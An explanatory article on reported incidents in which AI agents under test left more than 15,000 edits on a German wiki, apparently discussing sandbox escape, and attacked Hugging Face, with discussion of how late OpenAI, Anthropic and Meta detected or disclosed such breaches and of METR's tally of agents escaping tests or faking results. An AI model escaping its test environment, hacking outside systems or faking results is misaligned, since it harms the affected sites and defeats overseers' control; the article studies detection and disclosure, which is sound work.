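The site normally gets one edit every six months, so the moderator needed no software to see that something was wrong, but treated the posts as spam. Business Today (2026) reports that the clean-up took at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks, and that for a time agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100. About half the agents had given themselves names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but the moderator had no reason to take those names seriously and no obvious place to report them.

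OpenAI was better placed to investigate because the agents' web traffic apparently passed through its own systems, so it probably had records of the posts as they were made.

The outside researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. After the Hugging Face attack, they searched the open web for other signs of unauthorised agents. They asked an AI model to list kinds of website where agents might leave messages, then checked the candidates. Their search was only partly open-ended, because they already knew from the Hugging Face attack what to look for, as New York's epidemiologists did from Hurricane Sandy.

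Searches became much faster once the wiki provided a second example. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding further sites, the first within hours of the report. Reuters soon reported at least ten more, including a school chemistry wiki and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. Researchers attributed this activity to OpenAI's agents as well.

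### How many edits, and when OpenAI knew

Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages on the site under 3,700 names. Senator Blumenthal (2026) refers to nearly 20,000 messages, but on public websites in general. OpenAI's public statement gave no figure. "More than 15,000 edits" is the safest description because it is consistent with the other counts.

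It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story appeared on 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day but did not disclose what it had known or when, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Some officials probably knew by August.

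Some accounts suggest that OpenAI knew about the agents in June. Nolan reports that their activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or systems linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. But Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, which could not have ended it. The agents also returned briefly in July, which fits poorly with a deliberate shutdown. The activity may have stopped because a training run or test finished.

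*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) slightly overstates the case. Outsiders made the incident public, but OpenAI officials had learned of it somehow, and monitoring may have played a part. If it did, the three months between the first posts and the public report were due partly to a failure to disclose the incident, as well as a failure to detect it.

How OpenAI classified the wiki incident may also have mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that the company had an established procedure for security incidents, which it used for Hugging Face, but treated the wiki as misalignment, which it had no clear standard for disclosing. A signal that fits no established category is easy to neglect, as happened in New York with the patients recorded as a "school incident".

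Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

### What Anthropic and Meta found

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Since tests at three major developers reached beyond their intended limits, the cause is unlikely to have been specific to OpenAI.

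The timing could mean that the companies' monitoring had failed and they found old incidents only when Hugging Face gave them a reason to search. It could also mean that they already knew about the incidents but failed to disclose them until they felt obliged to. On 10 August, dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent security lapses. Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) describes both replies as incomplete.

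These disclosures don't show how often such incidents occur. Estimating that would require knowing how many comparable tests each company had run, how thoroughly it had searched the records, and how many other developers had searched and found nothing.

### How far two case reports can be trusted

Doctors use case reports to describe something new, such as an unfamiliar illness or an unexpected side effect. One well-documented case can prove that something is possible and show how it happened. The Hugging Face incident proves that agents can coordinate an attack on a real company without instructions to do so, and that a company can receive several warnings and still fail to prevent the attack. One incident is not enough to estimate how often either will happen.

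Hindsight makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its responders investigated and correctly dismissed. Letting the test continue was a poor decision if the alert of 27 June was one of three that summer, but it is easier to defend if the alert was one of 3,000, since a rule that stopped every such test would have stopped a great many harmless ones. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote in its summary, published the same day, that they "should have".

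The defence that the danger was clear only in hindsight is weakest for 5 July. By then, responders had found that agents had taken over an important internal service, which was already a serious incident. Before restarting the tests, they had reason to ask why the agents had done this, even if they could not foresee the attack on Hugging Face.

Conspicuous incidents are also more likely to come to light. The agents in these two cases sent tens of thousands of messages, often used names that pointed to their developer, and damaged a company that was able to investigate. A single agent that broke into one system and left no messages would have been much harder to find. The lags of nine days and about three months come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, and, as in the outbreak simulations, leaving out the missed events makes detection look faster than it is.

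Larger collections of cases help with some of these problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers, with access to the models and their training data, lead or review investigations of the worst ones. That could show whether failures to act, like OpenAI's in June, are common. But the 44 documented incidents don't show how many others went unrecorded.

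Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of unseen cases by comparing two independent searches. If one team finds 12 websites that agents have used, another finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The teams found 16 different sites between them, so an estimated four were missed. The volunteers who searched in September mostly started from the same report and knew about one another's discoveries, so their lists would overlap too much and make the estimate too low. Teams working separately, with different methods, could produce a better estimate for public websites. Only the companies have the records needed to search for activity inside their own networks.
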